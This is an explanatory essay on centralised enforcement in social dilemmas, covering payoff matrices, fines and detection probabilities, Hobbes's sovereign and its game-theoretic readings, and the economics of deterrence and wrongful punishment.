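# Centralised enforcement in social dilemmas: the sovereign, mechanism design, punishment institutions and third parties

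## Social dilemmas and what an enforcer changes

A social dilemma is a situation in which every member of a group would do better if all cooperated than if all defected, yet each has some reason to defect. Fisheries are a standard example. A boat that lands one more load keeps its full value but bears only a fraction of the damage to the fish stock, so the fleet goes on fishing until there is little left to catch. By 1989, catches of cod, flounder and haddock on the Georges Bank, off New England, had fallen to a quarter of their level in the 1960s. Elinor Ostrom writes in *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of her *Governing the Commons* (1990), that everyone knew the cause but those concerned could not agree on a cure. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, describes a pollution alert in Eugene, Oregon, during which the city wants its residents to walk or cycle. One car adds next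 to nothing to the smog, and a cyclist breathes the drivers' exhaust anyway, so each resident is better off driving, even though all are worse off when everyone drives.

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people need a common power strong enough to punish whoever breaks their agreements. This is a form of centralised enforcement, in which some party observes what people do and rewards or penalises them so that they no longer gain by defecting. Governments and regulators work this way, and computer scientists have built small software versions for groups of learning programs.

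### Four payoffs and two motives

The smallest social dilemma has two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. R (for reward) is what each gets when both cooperate, and P (for punishment) what each gets when both defect. If one player defects on a cooperator, the defector gets T (for temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). "Punishment" is an unlucky name in this context, since nobody imposes P on anyone; it is only the bad outcome that two defectors produce between them. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, count a game of this kind as a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

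- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the sucker.
- R > (T + S)/2: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of being the exploiter or the sucker.
- T > R, or P > S, or both: there is some reason to defect.

The condition on (T + S)/2 excludes games in which two players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) writes it as 2R > T + S and interprets it as a preference of the group. The two forms are equivalent, but a group total makes sense only if one person's payoff can be added to another's. Dawes deliberately avoids such sums because it is hard to weigh a driver's convenience against harm to a cyclist's lungs. His definition compares each person's payoffs only with that person's other payoffs.

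The incentive to defect has two parts, greed and fear. Greed is T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator. Fear is P − S, the loss a player avoids by defecting against another defector. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* notes that these terms refer to differences between payoffs and imply nothing about players' feelings. It also names a third difference, the value of exchange (R − P), which is what each player gains if the pair moves from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

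Three games show the possible combinations.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or catch hares separately. Neither gains by deserting a partner who keeps hunting the stag, so the only reason to defect is fear of being left to hunt it alone and getting nothing. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and swerving counts as cooperating. Each would like to hold course while the other swerves, so greed is a reason to defect. Fear is not, because a driver who expects the other to hold course is better off swerving. Players in the prisoner's dilemma have both motives to defect.

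Dawes's definition covers only the prisoner's dilemma and its many-player versions, because it requires that defection bring a higher payoff whatever the others do. The wider definition is now common in work on learning agents. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) states it with separate payoffs for each player, so that one may have more to gain from defecting than the other. The wider definition is more useful to someone who wants to intervene because, as *Diagnosing Social Dilemmas* argues, different incentive structures create different problems for a group and may need different solutions.

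### Dominance and equilibrium

An action strictly dominates another when it gives a player a higher payoff no matter what everybody else does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a cooperator gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and a player facing a defector gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, and a player who sees this doesn't need to predict what the other will do.

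Neither the stag hunt nor chicken has a dominant action, so such games are usually analysed using the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) lists the equilibria in which nobody randomises. The prisoner's dilemma has one, mutual defection. The stag hunt has two, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so a pair can get stuck defecting even though mutual cooperation would also be stable. Chicken also has two, each with one player cooperating and the other defecting.

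A Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by changing plans alone, so it can include a threat that the player making it would not want to carry out. Suppose that an enforcer threatens to fine a player for defecting, that collecting the fine would cost the enforcer more than it brings in, and that the player believes the threat and cooperates. This is a Nash equilibrium, because the player would be fined for defecting and the threat costs the enforcer nothing as long as nobody defects. But if the player did defect, the enforcer would do better not to collect the fine. Subgame perfection rules out such equilibria by requiring the players' plans to form a Nash equilibrium from every decision point onward, including the points that play never reaches.

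When players face different incentives, an enforcer may need to penalise only one of them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models in social dilemmas, uses a trust game in which an investor decides whether to hand over more money and a trustee, without seeing that decision, decides whether to share the proceeds. If both cooperate, each gets 10. If the investor hands over the money and the trustee keeps the proceeds, the trustee gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. If the investor holds back, she gets 6 when the trustee shares and 4 when he does not, while he gets 2 by sharing and 4 by keeping. The trustee therefore does better by keeping the money whatever the investor does. The investor has no greed, since she does better by investing if the trustee shares, and she defects only because she can predict that he won't. A penalty of more than 10 for keeping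 the money would be enough to make the trustee share, and the investor would then cooperate without facing a penalty herself.

Real agents follow this logic to different degrees. Tewolde and colleagues put six language models through four one-shot dilemmas, and the recent ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, almost always defected. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though it mostly withheld its share when the task was to contribute to a common pool. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points, so the experiment shows only that the models can recognise a dominant action and will play it when given that goal. People are less consistent. Dawes observes that many would not rob a bank even if they were sure of getting away with it, and that most take the trouble to vote although a single ballot almost never decides anything. Conscience,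 social norms and concern for others shape what people want, so a table of money payoffs can have the form of a dilemma even when the people in it do not face one.

### The public goods game

Much of the experimental work on punishment uses groups, and its standard instrument is the public goods game. Take five players with an endowment of 20 units each. Every player decides how much to put into a common pool; the experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among all five, whatever each of them put in. A unit contributed becomes 1.5 units for the group, of which 0.3 returns to the giver. The giver is 0.7 worse off, and the other four gain 1.2 between them. Each player's payoff is

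20 − (own contribution) + 0.3 × (total contributions).

If all five players contribute everything, each ends with 30. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player contributes nothing while the other four contribute everything, the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24. If only one player contributes everything and the rest contribute nothing, the contributor ends with 6 and the others with 26. Greed is therefore 44 − 30 = 14, fear is 20 − 6 = 14, and contributing nothing is the dominant strategy.

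The dilemma exists only when the multiplier lies between 1 and the number of players. If it is below 1, contributing reduces the group's total wealth. If it is above the number of players, a giver gets back more than one unit for each unit contributed. Within the range, adding players while the multiplier stays fixed strengthens the incentive to withhold, because a giver gets back less of each unit. The three-player version in *CoopEval* also multiplies by 1.5, so a giver gets back 0.5 of each unit.

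### What a penalty does to the matrix

Let an enforcer take 2 units from anyone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| Without penalty | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Penalty of 2 on defection | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

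Against a cooperator, cooperating now yields 3 and defecting yields 2. Against a defector, cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields −1. Cooperation is therefore dominant, so both players cooperate, each receives 3, and neither is fined. In general, a penalty of *f* lowers T and P by *f*. This reduces both greed and fear by *f*, so cooperation becomes dominant once *f* exceeds the larger of the two. In this matrix, any penalty above 1 is enough. In the public goods game, the penalty must exceed 0.7 per unit withheld.

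A reward of 2 for cooperating would shift the comparisons by the same amount (5 against 4, and 2 against 1), but the enforcer would have to pay it every time players cooperate.

In the stag hunt a penalty can be temporary, because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and the enforcer only has to get the players to it. Baumann and colleagues trained simple learning programs under a planner that handed out rewards and penalties, then switched the planner off. Cooperation lasted in the stag hunt but collapsed in the prisoner's dilemma.

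Ostrom works through the same calculation for two herders who share a meadow. Each makes 10 if both graze within its capacity and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder makes 11 and the other loses 1. Greed and fear are both 1, as in the matrix above, so a penalty of 2 again removes the incentive to overgraze, even though each herder has five times as much to gain from mutual cooperation. The size of the penalty needed therefore depends on the temptation and hardly at all on how much is at stake. The stake determines how much enforcement may cost. Each herder could pay nearly 10 for an enforcer and still do better than under mutual defection, whereas each player in the matrix could pay nearly 2. Dawes thinks this limit matters in practice, because the cost of rewarding or coercing people sometimes exceeds everything that society gains from their cooperation. He describes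 a collective farm where part of a worker's output pays for a policeman whose job is to stop that worker from selling produce privately, and who could himself be working on the farm.

Ostrom complains that advocates of central control tend to leave this cost out of their calculations. They also assume that the authority knows the meadow's capacity and never fines the wrong herder.

### Other ways out

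Fines, subsidies, taxes and payments between players all change the payoffs of a game. Other measures leave the payoffs alone and change what the players know about each other or how often they meet. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play another with probability δ. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects in every later round. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). One who defects now gets 4 and then 1 a round, for an expected total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 1/3 or more. This requires no enforcer, because the prospect of losing the partner's cooperation takes the place of the fine. If partners change from round to round, a record of each player's past conduct can serve the same purpose. Neither device guarantees cooperation, because permanent mutual defection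 remains an equilibrium.

Talk alone is weaker. Tewolde and colleagues leave non-binding messages out of their list of cooperation mechanisms because defection still dominates however much the players talk. Their reasoning does not apply to the stag hunt, where a hunter who is confident that his partner will hunt the stag does better by hunting it too.

A remedy can also change who makes the decision. Players can let a mediator move for them, and the mediator cooperates if the others have also delegated their moves. In *CoopEval*, players can choose their own moves instead.

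All of this differs from making defection impossible. A herder who faces a fine for overgrazing can still overgraze and pay, and he will if the extra animals are worth more to him than the fine. A gate that admits only his quota removes that choice. Because the fine comes after the fact, it works only if someone observes the overgrazing and the herder wants to avoid a loss, so it fails on someone who has nothing to lose or does not respond to losses. The gate works whatever the herder wants, but whoever controls it must know the right quota beforehand and control access to the whole meadow. It also stops the rare herder who has a good reason to exceed his quota. Baumann and colleagues also treat changing the available actions as separate from adding rewards and penalties, though their example adds an action, a means for players to punish one another. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation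 in intertemporal social dilemmas* gives its learning agents such an action, a "fining beam" that takes 1 point from its user and 50 from its target, in a world where an apple is worth 1.

### The arrangements to compare

Four questions apply to every arrangement that might hold a group to cooperation. What must it know? What power must it hold? Who pays for it, and why would it act as intended? The main candidates are these:

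- **Sovereign:** a single enforcer with a monopoly of punishment, who stands outside the agreement that he enforces.
- **Mechanism:** a rule, fixed in advance, that turns agents' reports or actions into outcomes and payments.
- **Peers:** group members who give up some of their own payoff to reduce that of a defector.
- **Punishment institution:** a body that members fund before anyone has acted, and that punishes defectors for them.
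- **Third party:** a judge, bystander or specialised enforcer who is not a player in the dilemma.
- **Mediator:** a trusted party with a published plan, to which players may delegate their move.
- **Contract:** an enforced agreement under which players pay one another according to what each of them does.

Ostrom notes that when game theorists call a contract binding, they mean that an outside actor enforces it without fail, so the four questions apply to that actor too.

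## Hobbes's argument for a sovereign

Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, wanted to show what happens to people who have no government to keep the peace, a condition that he called the state of nature. He wrote at the time of the English civil wars, when his readers could see something like it around them. His argument runs through chapters 13 to 18 and has six steps:

1. People are roughly equal. The weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others, so nobody is strong enough to be safe on his own.
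2. Equals have three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes them attack for gain; diffidence (distrust), which makes them attack for safety; and glory, which makes them attack for reputation.
3. Where no common power holds them in check, these quarrels produce a war of everyone against everyone.
4. Reason tells each person to give up his right to do whatever he likes, provided that others give up theirs. But without a power to enforce such an agreement, whoever keeps his side first puts himself at the mercy of the rest.
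5. That power must be single and lasting. People who each follow their own judgement get in one another's way, and an alliance against a common enemy falls apart once it has won.
6. Everyone should therefore agree with everyone else to authorise one man, or one assembly, to act for them all. Fear of his punishments makes it safe to keep agreements, and there is peace.

Hobbes considers people to be at war for as long as each knows that the others are ready to fight, even when no one is fighting. He compares war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. This state is enough to ruin people, because nobody plants or builds if he expects to lose the proceeds. Hobbes doubts that the whole world ever lived this way, but he points out that people lock their doors and chests even though they have laws and armed officers to protect them.

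Distrust is the main cause of conflict in Hobbes's argument. If my neighbour might attack me, the safest thing I can do is overpower him first, and he can reason the same way about me. Hobbes calls striking first "anticipation". He thinks distrust drives even people with no taste for conquest to do it, since those who only defend themselves cannot hold out for long.

The obvious remedy is a promise not to attack. Hobbes calls this a covenant, a contract in which at least one side performs later and the other has to trust it in the meantime. Without enforcement, a reasonable suspicion is enough to void the covenant. To hold people to their covenants, Hobbes requires "some punishment greater than the benefit they expect by the breach". If the other side keeps its word, the benefit of a breach is T − R (greed), so a punishment greater than this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Cooperation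 is dominant only if the punishment also exceeds P − S (fear). Hobbes's argument doesn't require dominance, because he thinks people under an effective power no longer have good reason to fear a breach by others.

### The Foole

Hobbes takes up an objection from a character he calls the Foole. The Foole admits that people make covenants and that breaking one counts as injustice. He asks only why he should keep his word when breaking it would benefit him, especially if he would gain a kingdom.

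Hobbes holds that a promise binds nobody if neither side has performed and no power stands over them. The Foole's question therefore arises only when the other side has already done its part or when someone can compel the Foole to do his. Hobbes then argues that we should judge a choice by what the chooser could expect, so a breach that would normally end in ruin is unreasonable even if it happens to turn out well. The Foole should expect ruin because nobody survives a state of war without allies, and a man who shows that he would cheat his allies can stay among them only if they misjudge him, which he cannot count on. Seizing a throne is also unreasonable, because the attempt will probably fail and, if it succeeds, will teach others to do the same to him.

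This argument relies on reputation, so it gives no reason to cooperate to a Foole who is sure that nobody will find out. Under a sovereign, whether a breach is worthwhile depends on the chance of detection. Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, gives an example in which an undetected breach is worth 6 and a detected one −2, because the sovereign executes the offender. If the Foole puts the chance of detection at 3/8, a breach is worth 3 to him on average, which is less than the 4 he gets from mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, any chance of detection above 1/4 makes a breach worth less than mutual cooperation.

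The reply also raises a problem for Hobbes, because it assumes that there are alliances in the state of nature whose members keep their agreements with one another because they fear exclusion. If that fear can hold an alliance together, Hobbes needs to explain why it could not hold a larger society together too.

### Which game is it?

John Rawls called the state of nature the classic example of the prisoner's dilemma, and David Gauthier, in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), compared it to the problem of international disarmament. On their reading, attack is the dominant strategy, so the enforcer must change the payoffs with a penalty larger than both the gain from attacking someone peaceful (greed) and the loss avoided by attacking someone who attacks (fear).

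Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, object that reading Hobbes's argument as a prisoner's dilemma gives distrust no role. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player attacks even if he is certain the other will not. Yet Hobbes mentions people who would "be glad to be at ease within modest bounds" and who attack only because they cannot be sure of the others.

Moehler therefore prefers the assurance game, which is the stag hunt under another name. The payoffs in his example are these:

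| Assurance game | Other cooperates | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | −2, 3 |
| Attack | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

Greed is −1 and fear is 2. If *p* is the probability that the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) and attacking is worth 3*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 2/3, so a player cooperates only if he thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. Moehler finds support in the order of Hobbes's laws of nature. One law requires people to lay down their rights if others do, and a separate law requires them to keep their covenants. He takes the first to address a problem of assurance, which people must solve to leave the state of nature, and the second to address a problem of compliance, which arises only after they have left.

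Enforcement is easier here. A penalty of 2 or more would remove every reason to attack, but even a penalty of 1 lowers the required confidence from two-thirds to one-third. Anything else that makes people expect cooperation, such as a public and credible commitment by each of them, would also help.

The weakness of the assurance game, as Schaefer and Sohn point out, is that peace is one of its equilibria. Hobbes claims to prove that war is inevitable, but in this game it is only possible. People could also talk or take turns to show good faith, which would make peace more likely. Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, defends the reading on the ground that the worst outcome is death. He thinks people will therefore choose whatever rules out the worst case, and only attacking does so. This defence preserves Hobbes's conclusion but assumes that everyone is extremely cautious.

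Peaceful people can also be drawn into war if there are aggressors among them. Hobbes writes of men who take pleasure in conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Gregory Kavka, one of the philosophers who applied game theory to Hobbes, called these men dominators and everyone else moderates. Eggers argues that, with both types present, no single payoff matrix can describe the state of nature. Two dominators face a prisoner's dilemma and two moderates face an assurance game, while a moderate who meets a dominator has good reason to attack because the dominator will attack whatever the moderate does.

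However, people can't tell whether they have met a moderate or a dominator. Hun Chung (2015) models this as a Bayesian game, in which players know how common each type is but not which type their opponent is. According to Schaefer and Sohn, war is the only equilibrium in his model if there is a substantial share of dominators or if people set an arbitrarily high value on their lives, and the more they value their lives, the fewer dominators it takes. Moehler's payoffs show why. If the sucker's payoff is −2, moderates who expect other moderates to cooperate and dominators to attack will stop cooperating once a third of the population are dominators. If the sucker's payoff is −20, one dominator in 21 people is enough.

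Peter Vanderschraaf (2006) reached a stronger result by simulation. His players vary in their preferences and learn from experience which action serves them best, and even a tiny proportion of dominators drives the whole population towards war. Without dominators, there is no war in his model. Schaefer and Sohn think the model still gives dominators too large a role, because Hobbes has already derived war by the time he mentions them in chapter 13. In their own model, people care about how much they have compared with others and are unsure how much others care about this, which alone makes trust break down.

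If the problem is a few dominators, an enforcer only has to change their payoffs, and he need not know who they are. A heavy penalty for attacking does not fall on anyone who would rather live in peace, and once moderates believe that it deters dominators, they have the assurance of safety they lacked. But the penalty must outweigh the pleasure a dominator takes in conquest, which may be much greater than his material gain.

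Eggers thinks all these readings start too late, because people must have something to fight over before they can distrust one another. He considers two people who need the same thing to survive. If one gives it up he dies, and if both give it up both die, so they can only fight. One gains exactly what the other loses, which makes this a zero-sum game, in which mutual cooperation is not available. His argument only requires that such conflicts sometimes happen, because people who know this will try to build up reserves and power in advance, at other people's expense.

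Penalties are useless when people are fighting over goods they need to survive. Someone who will die without the last sack of grain has nothing more to lose if the punishment for taking it is death. More grain can help. Eggers observes that a sovereign may provide this indirectly, because people plant more when they expect to keep their harvest, and a central authority can distribute goods better. A sovereign can also protect the owner against others who need his grain as badly as he does, but that determines who survives without removing the conflict.

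People also compete over things they want but can live without. On Eggers's analysis, two moderates who both reach for such a thing are playing a game of chicken, since each would rather give it up than fight. Here a rule can achieve most of what a penalty would. One of Hobbes's rules is that things people cannot divide or share should go to one of them by lot, or to each in turn.

### Repetition without a state

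These games describe a single encounter, but people in the state of nature may meet repeatedly. Michael Taylor argued in *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987) that cooperation can be rational in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, even among many players. If he is right, Hobbes has not shown that people need a sovereign.

Players who cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for ever, are following what game theorists call the grim trigger. It works if they give enough weight to the next round. This weight δ, the discount factor, may reflect impatience as well as the chance that there will be no next round. Whatever the payoffs, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

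R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is again 1/3. For Ostrom's two herders it is (11 − 10)/(11 − 0), or only 1/11. A larger stake hardly changes the fine an enforcer must threaten. But it makes cooperating without an enforcer much easier, because each person has more to lose when cooperation ends.

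The derivation assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If the players know, they defect in that round. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Defenders of Hobbes can reply that Taylor's mechanism suits a village better than a nation. Moehler points to a critique of Taylor by Per Molander (1992) that concerns large groups in particular. The threshold rises only slightly as a group grows. In the public goods game, it is (44 − 30)/(44 − 20), or about 0.58, with five players and about 0.66 with fifty players and the same multiplier. But the threat works less well in a larger group, because if one member defects, all the others must stop contributing, and they punish one another along with the culprit. If each person defects by accident, or seems to, in one round out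 of a hundred, two players will cooperate for about fifty rounds on average before triggering the punishment, and fifty players for only two or three.

Players must also notice defection to respond to it. If a player in the two-person game expects the other to notice only one defection in four, the discount factor he needs to cooperate rises from 1/3 to 2/3. The Foole raises the same problem, since he breaks his word only when he thinks nobody will notice.

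Even when everyone sees everything and cares about the future, the condition shows only that cooperation can last once it exists. Permanent war is also an equilibrium, as are countless patterns between war and cooperation. Schaefer and Sohn conclude that the repeated game predicts neither war nor peace. This is a serious problem for Hobbes, who claims to deduce war. It also means Taylor can conclude only that a stateless society might be peaceful.

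Moehler instead has the sovereign carry out the grim trigger. Once society exists, the sovereign permanently excludes or kills anyone who defects even once. Unlike the version that players carry out themselves, this punishes only the offender, so the others can go on cooperating. But it fits poorly with two of Hobbes's own laws of nature. One requires people to pardon offenders who repent and give security for the future, and the other allows punishment only for the good that will follow.

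### What the sovereign does besides punish

Hobbes's sovereign decides what counts as defection before he punishes anyone for it. Hobbes holds that where there is no common power there is no property and no injustice, so nobody can steal a sheep or overgraze a meadow until the sovereign has settled who owns the sheep and how many may graze. He therefore sets many of the rules of the game himself, whereas an enforcer like the planner that Baumann and colleagues trained only subtracts fines from the payoffs of a game that is already defined.

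The sovereign also judges disputes. People who want to obey a rule may still disagree about what somebody did or whether it broke the rule, and Hobbes thinks they remain close to war until they accept a third person's decision. He holds that nobody is fit to judge his own case, and neither is anyone who stands to profit if one side wins, because he regards such a profit as a bribe even if the judge cannot avoid it. (John Locke later gave everyone in the state of nature the right to punish offenders, which makes people judges in their own cause.) A planner in a computer experiment has no such disputes to settle, because the program records every action.

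The sovereign makes no promise to his subjects that he could break. They covenant with one another and, as Moehler explains, hand him their power as a free gift. This leaves open what would stop him from abusing that power. His subjects keep one right against him, because Hobbes thinks that nobody can give up the right to resist a person who comes to kill, wound or imprison him. This is why armed men lead criminals to execution even though the criminals once consented to the law.

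### Who sets up the sovereign?

If people in the state of nature cannot keep agreements, it is hard to see how they could keep the agreement that creates a sovereign, and if they can keep that agreement, perhaps they don't need a sovereign. The peace he brings is itself a collective good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they helped establish it, so each person would prefer to leave the work and danger to others.

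Jean Hampton offered the best-known answer in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). *Critical Notice*, Zenzinger's review of the book, sets it out in three parts. The first is submission. Once there is a candidate, a person who holds out alone faces the combined strength of the candidate and everyone who has submitted, so submitting is better whatever the others do. The second is the choice of a candidate. Everyone would like to be sovereign but would rather have somebody else than nobody, so they need to agree on one person. They could do this by bargaining or by repeated ballots in which votes shift towards the likely winner. The third is the recruitment of people to carry out the punishments. Hampton denies that this is a prisoner's dilemma and compares it to draining a meadow that needs a fixed number of workers. If the group is one worker short, the next person does better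 by helping than by staying at home.

Zenzinger objects that this does not fit Hampton's own account of why there is war. Hampton blames short-sighted people, who cannot or will not look beyond the present encounter, and prudent people who fight because they cannot tell whom they are facing. But short-sighted people would not bargain patiently or change their votes from one ballot to the next, so the prudent would have to set up the sovereign by themselves and force him on the rest. They would have to be few enough for war to break out but numerous enough to end it.

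Zenzinger tries to calculate where that range lies. In one example, mutual cooperation is worth 3, mutual defection is worth 1, and the other person recognises a prudent partner half the time. He finds that prudent people cooperate only if they make up more than 60 per cent of the population. But he double-counts people who are short-sighted and also fail to recognise prudence. Counting them once lowers the threshold to 50 per cent. This correction strengthens his objection, because in this example the prudent are then never a majority in a population at war.

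Kavka also treats the founding of the state as a two-stage coordination problem that rational people could solve. Moehler remarks that Kavka's argument "operates at some distance from Hobbes' text", but it fits Moehler's own reading, on which people already prefer peace and are waiting only for a sign that others will join them. The circularity objection is much harder to answer if the state of nature is a prisoner's dilemma.

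Eggers thinks Hobbes can ignore the objection. Hobbes wanted to persuade people who already had a government to obey it, so he needed to show only that life without one is terrible. If nobody could escape the state of nature, people would have even more reason not to fall into it. Hobbes himself allows that a sovereign may come to power by conquest.

### AI developers who would slow down together

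Eggers's answer is of little use to a group that wants a common enforcer but has none. Suppose that a company developing AI says it would slow down if its rivals did. It could say this in an assurance game and mean it, because it would rather have everyone slow down than pull ahead alone, or in a prisoner's dilemma, where it would gain from its rivals slowing down but carry on at full speed itself. Learning that the company has withdrawn a promise to pause because its rivals made none doesn't show which game it is in either, since it could have been motivated by fear of falling behind or by hope of getting ahead.

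The remedy depends on the game. In an assurance game, a voluntary accord without penalties could be enough if each company can check what the others are doing. In a prisoner's dilemma, the accord would change nothing, and the companies would need a penalty larger than the gain from racing ahead. If most companies are willing to cooperate but one may not be, the penalty has to bind that one before the others can safely cooperate. A fine would not deter a company that expects to go bankrupt unless it comes first, because it is like the man who needs the last sack of grain. Governments can penalise companies in their own territory, but they have no sovereign above them, and Hobbes describes kings as facing one another like gladiators with their weapons drawn.

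Nobody outside the companies knows their true payoffs, and the people who run them may not know either. A company's actions after seeing its rivals slow down would be better evidence than its earlier statements.

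## How strong and how accurate enforcement must be

Hobbes asked for a punishment greater than the benefit of breaking an agreement. That is enough only if the enforcer catches everyone who breaks one. Suppose instead that it catches a defector with probability *p* and then takes *F* from him. His average penalty is *pF*, so cooperation is dominant when

*pF* > *g*,

where *g* is the larger of greed and fear. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, both are 1, so an enforcer that catches one defector in four must fine him more than 4. The condition compares averages, so it assumes that people are risk neutral, which means that they treat a one-in-four chance of losing 4 exactly like a certain loss of 1.

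### Catching more people or punishing them harder

This calculation is the core of the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from spending his time on something else. In this view, criminals have the same basic motivation as other people but face different gains and losses.

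If offenders are risk neutral, deterrence depends only on *pF*, the probability of being caught multiplied by the fine. A one-in-ten chance of a fine of 100 therefore deters them as well as a one-in-a-hundred chance of a fine of 1,000. But the first costs far more to enforce, because catching people takes police and courts, while a larger fine only moves more money from the offender to the public. The cheapest policy is then to catch very few offenders and impose enormous fines on them.

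Becker did not think this policy suited real offenders. He cites two statistical studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, which found that the number of offences usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. In his theory, this means that offenders like risk, so a small chance of a huge penalty deters them less than its average suggests. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give a reason why prison might work this way. People care less about the distant future, so the later years of a long sentence deter them less than the first ones.

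Becker aimed to minimise the total loss from crime and from fighting it, which can mean leaving some offences alone. Polinsky and Shavell show that, if catching people costs nothing extra, the best fine equals the harm divided by *p*, so that people offend only if they gain more than others lose. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this rule stops all defection, because a defector gains 1 and the other player loses 3. The resulting fine of 3/*p* is three times what deterrence requires. The rule also makes the enforcer's task easier, because it can base the fine on the harm without knowing how strongly anyone was tempted.

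### Punishing the wrong people

Enforcers also punish people who have done nothing wrong. Let *q* be the probability that a cooperator has to pay the fine in a given round. Cooperating now costs *qF* on average and defecting costs *pF*, so only the difference discourages defection. The condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* > *g*, or

*F* > *g*/(*p* − *q*).

Each cooperator then loses *qF* a round, which is at least about *qg*/(*p* − *q*). The table gives the smallest effective fine and this loss for the prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, P = 1 and *g* = 1.

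| Chance of fining a defector (*p*) | Chance of fining a cooperator (*q*) | Fine must exceed | Cooperator's average loss | What a cooperator keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row everyone cooperates, but the scheme uses up the whole gain from cooperation, so each player ends up with 1 a round, the same as if everyone defected and there were no enforcer.

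The cooperators' loss, *qg*/(*p* − *q*), equals *g*/(*p*/*q* − 1), so it depends on *p* and *q* only through their ratio. An enforcer that fines both defectors and cooperators twice as often can halve the fine, but cooperators lose as much as before. Enforcement leaves them better off than mutual defection only if *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + *g*/(R − P), which is 1.5 in this example. For Ostrom's two herders, who each gain 10 from mutual cooperation, the ratio need only exceed 1.1. If the enforcer is no more likely to fine defectors than cooperators, no fine can deter defection.

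Polinsky and Shavell derive the same result for police who stop drivers and test their breath. The test may clear a drunk driver or incriminate a sober one, and both mistakes weaken deterrence. Incriminating sober drivers weakens it because a driver who may have to pay even when sober has less to lose by driving drunk. They credit this point to Ivan Png (1986).

Demanding stronger proof protects innocent people, but it usually lets more of the guilty escape too. It can still leave cooperators better off. Suppose that stricter rules of evidence lower *p* from 0.6 to 0.3 and *q* from 0.1 to 0.02. The fine must then rise from 2 to about 3.6 to keep deterring defection, but a cooperator's average loss falls from 0.2 to about 0.07.

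The average loss from wrongful fines understates the harm they do. If people dislike risk, a cooperator who earns 3 a round and might be wrongly fined 10 suffers more than the average loss of 2. Polinsky and Shavell argue that this can justify a much smaller fine, since the people who obey a rule often far outnumber those who break it. Innocent people may also give up the activity, or take more care than is useful to avoid being mistaken for offenders. For example, a fishing crew that distrusts the inspector's scales might stay well below its quota.

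### What enforcement costs and where the fines go

If each member also pays *c* a round for inspectors, courts or computers, enforcement is worthwhile only if

*c* < R − P − *qg*/(*p* − *q*).

Each member can afford to pay at most 1.8 when *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.1, and 0 when *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.2.

This assumes that the group loses the fines. If the enforcer returns them to the members, a cooperator gets back on average what he pays in fines, and only the upkeep is lost. But an equal split among *n* members gives each offender back 1/*n* of his own fine, so the fine has to be *n*/(*n* − 1) times as large. It doubles in a pair and rises by a quarter in a group of five. Paying each fine only to the other members avoids this, but then they profit from every guilty verdict and have a reason to make false accusations. Even when the fines are shared, an unlucky innocent member can still lose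 10 in a single round in the worst case in the table.

An enforcer can refund a fine but cannot give back time spent in prison. Becker puts the social cost of a fine, apart from collection, at about zero because someone else receives the money. Imprisonment hurts the offender and also makes other people pay for guards, buildings and food.

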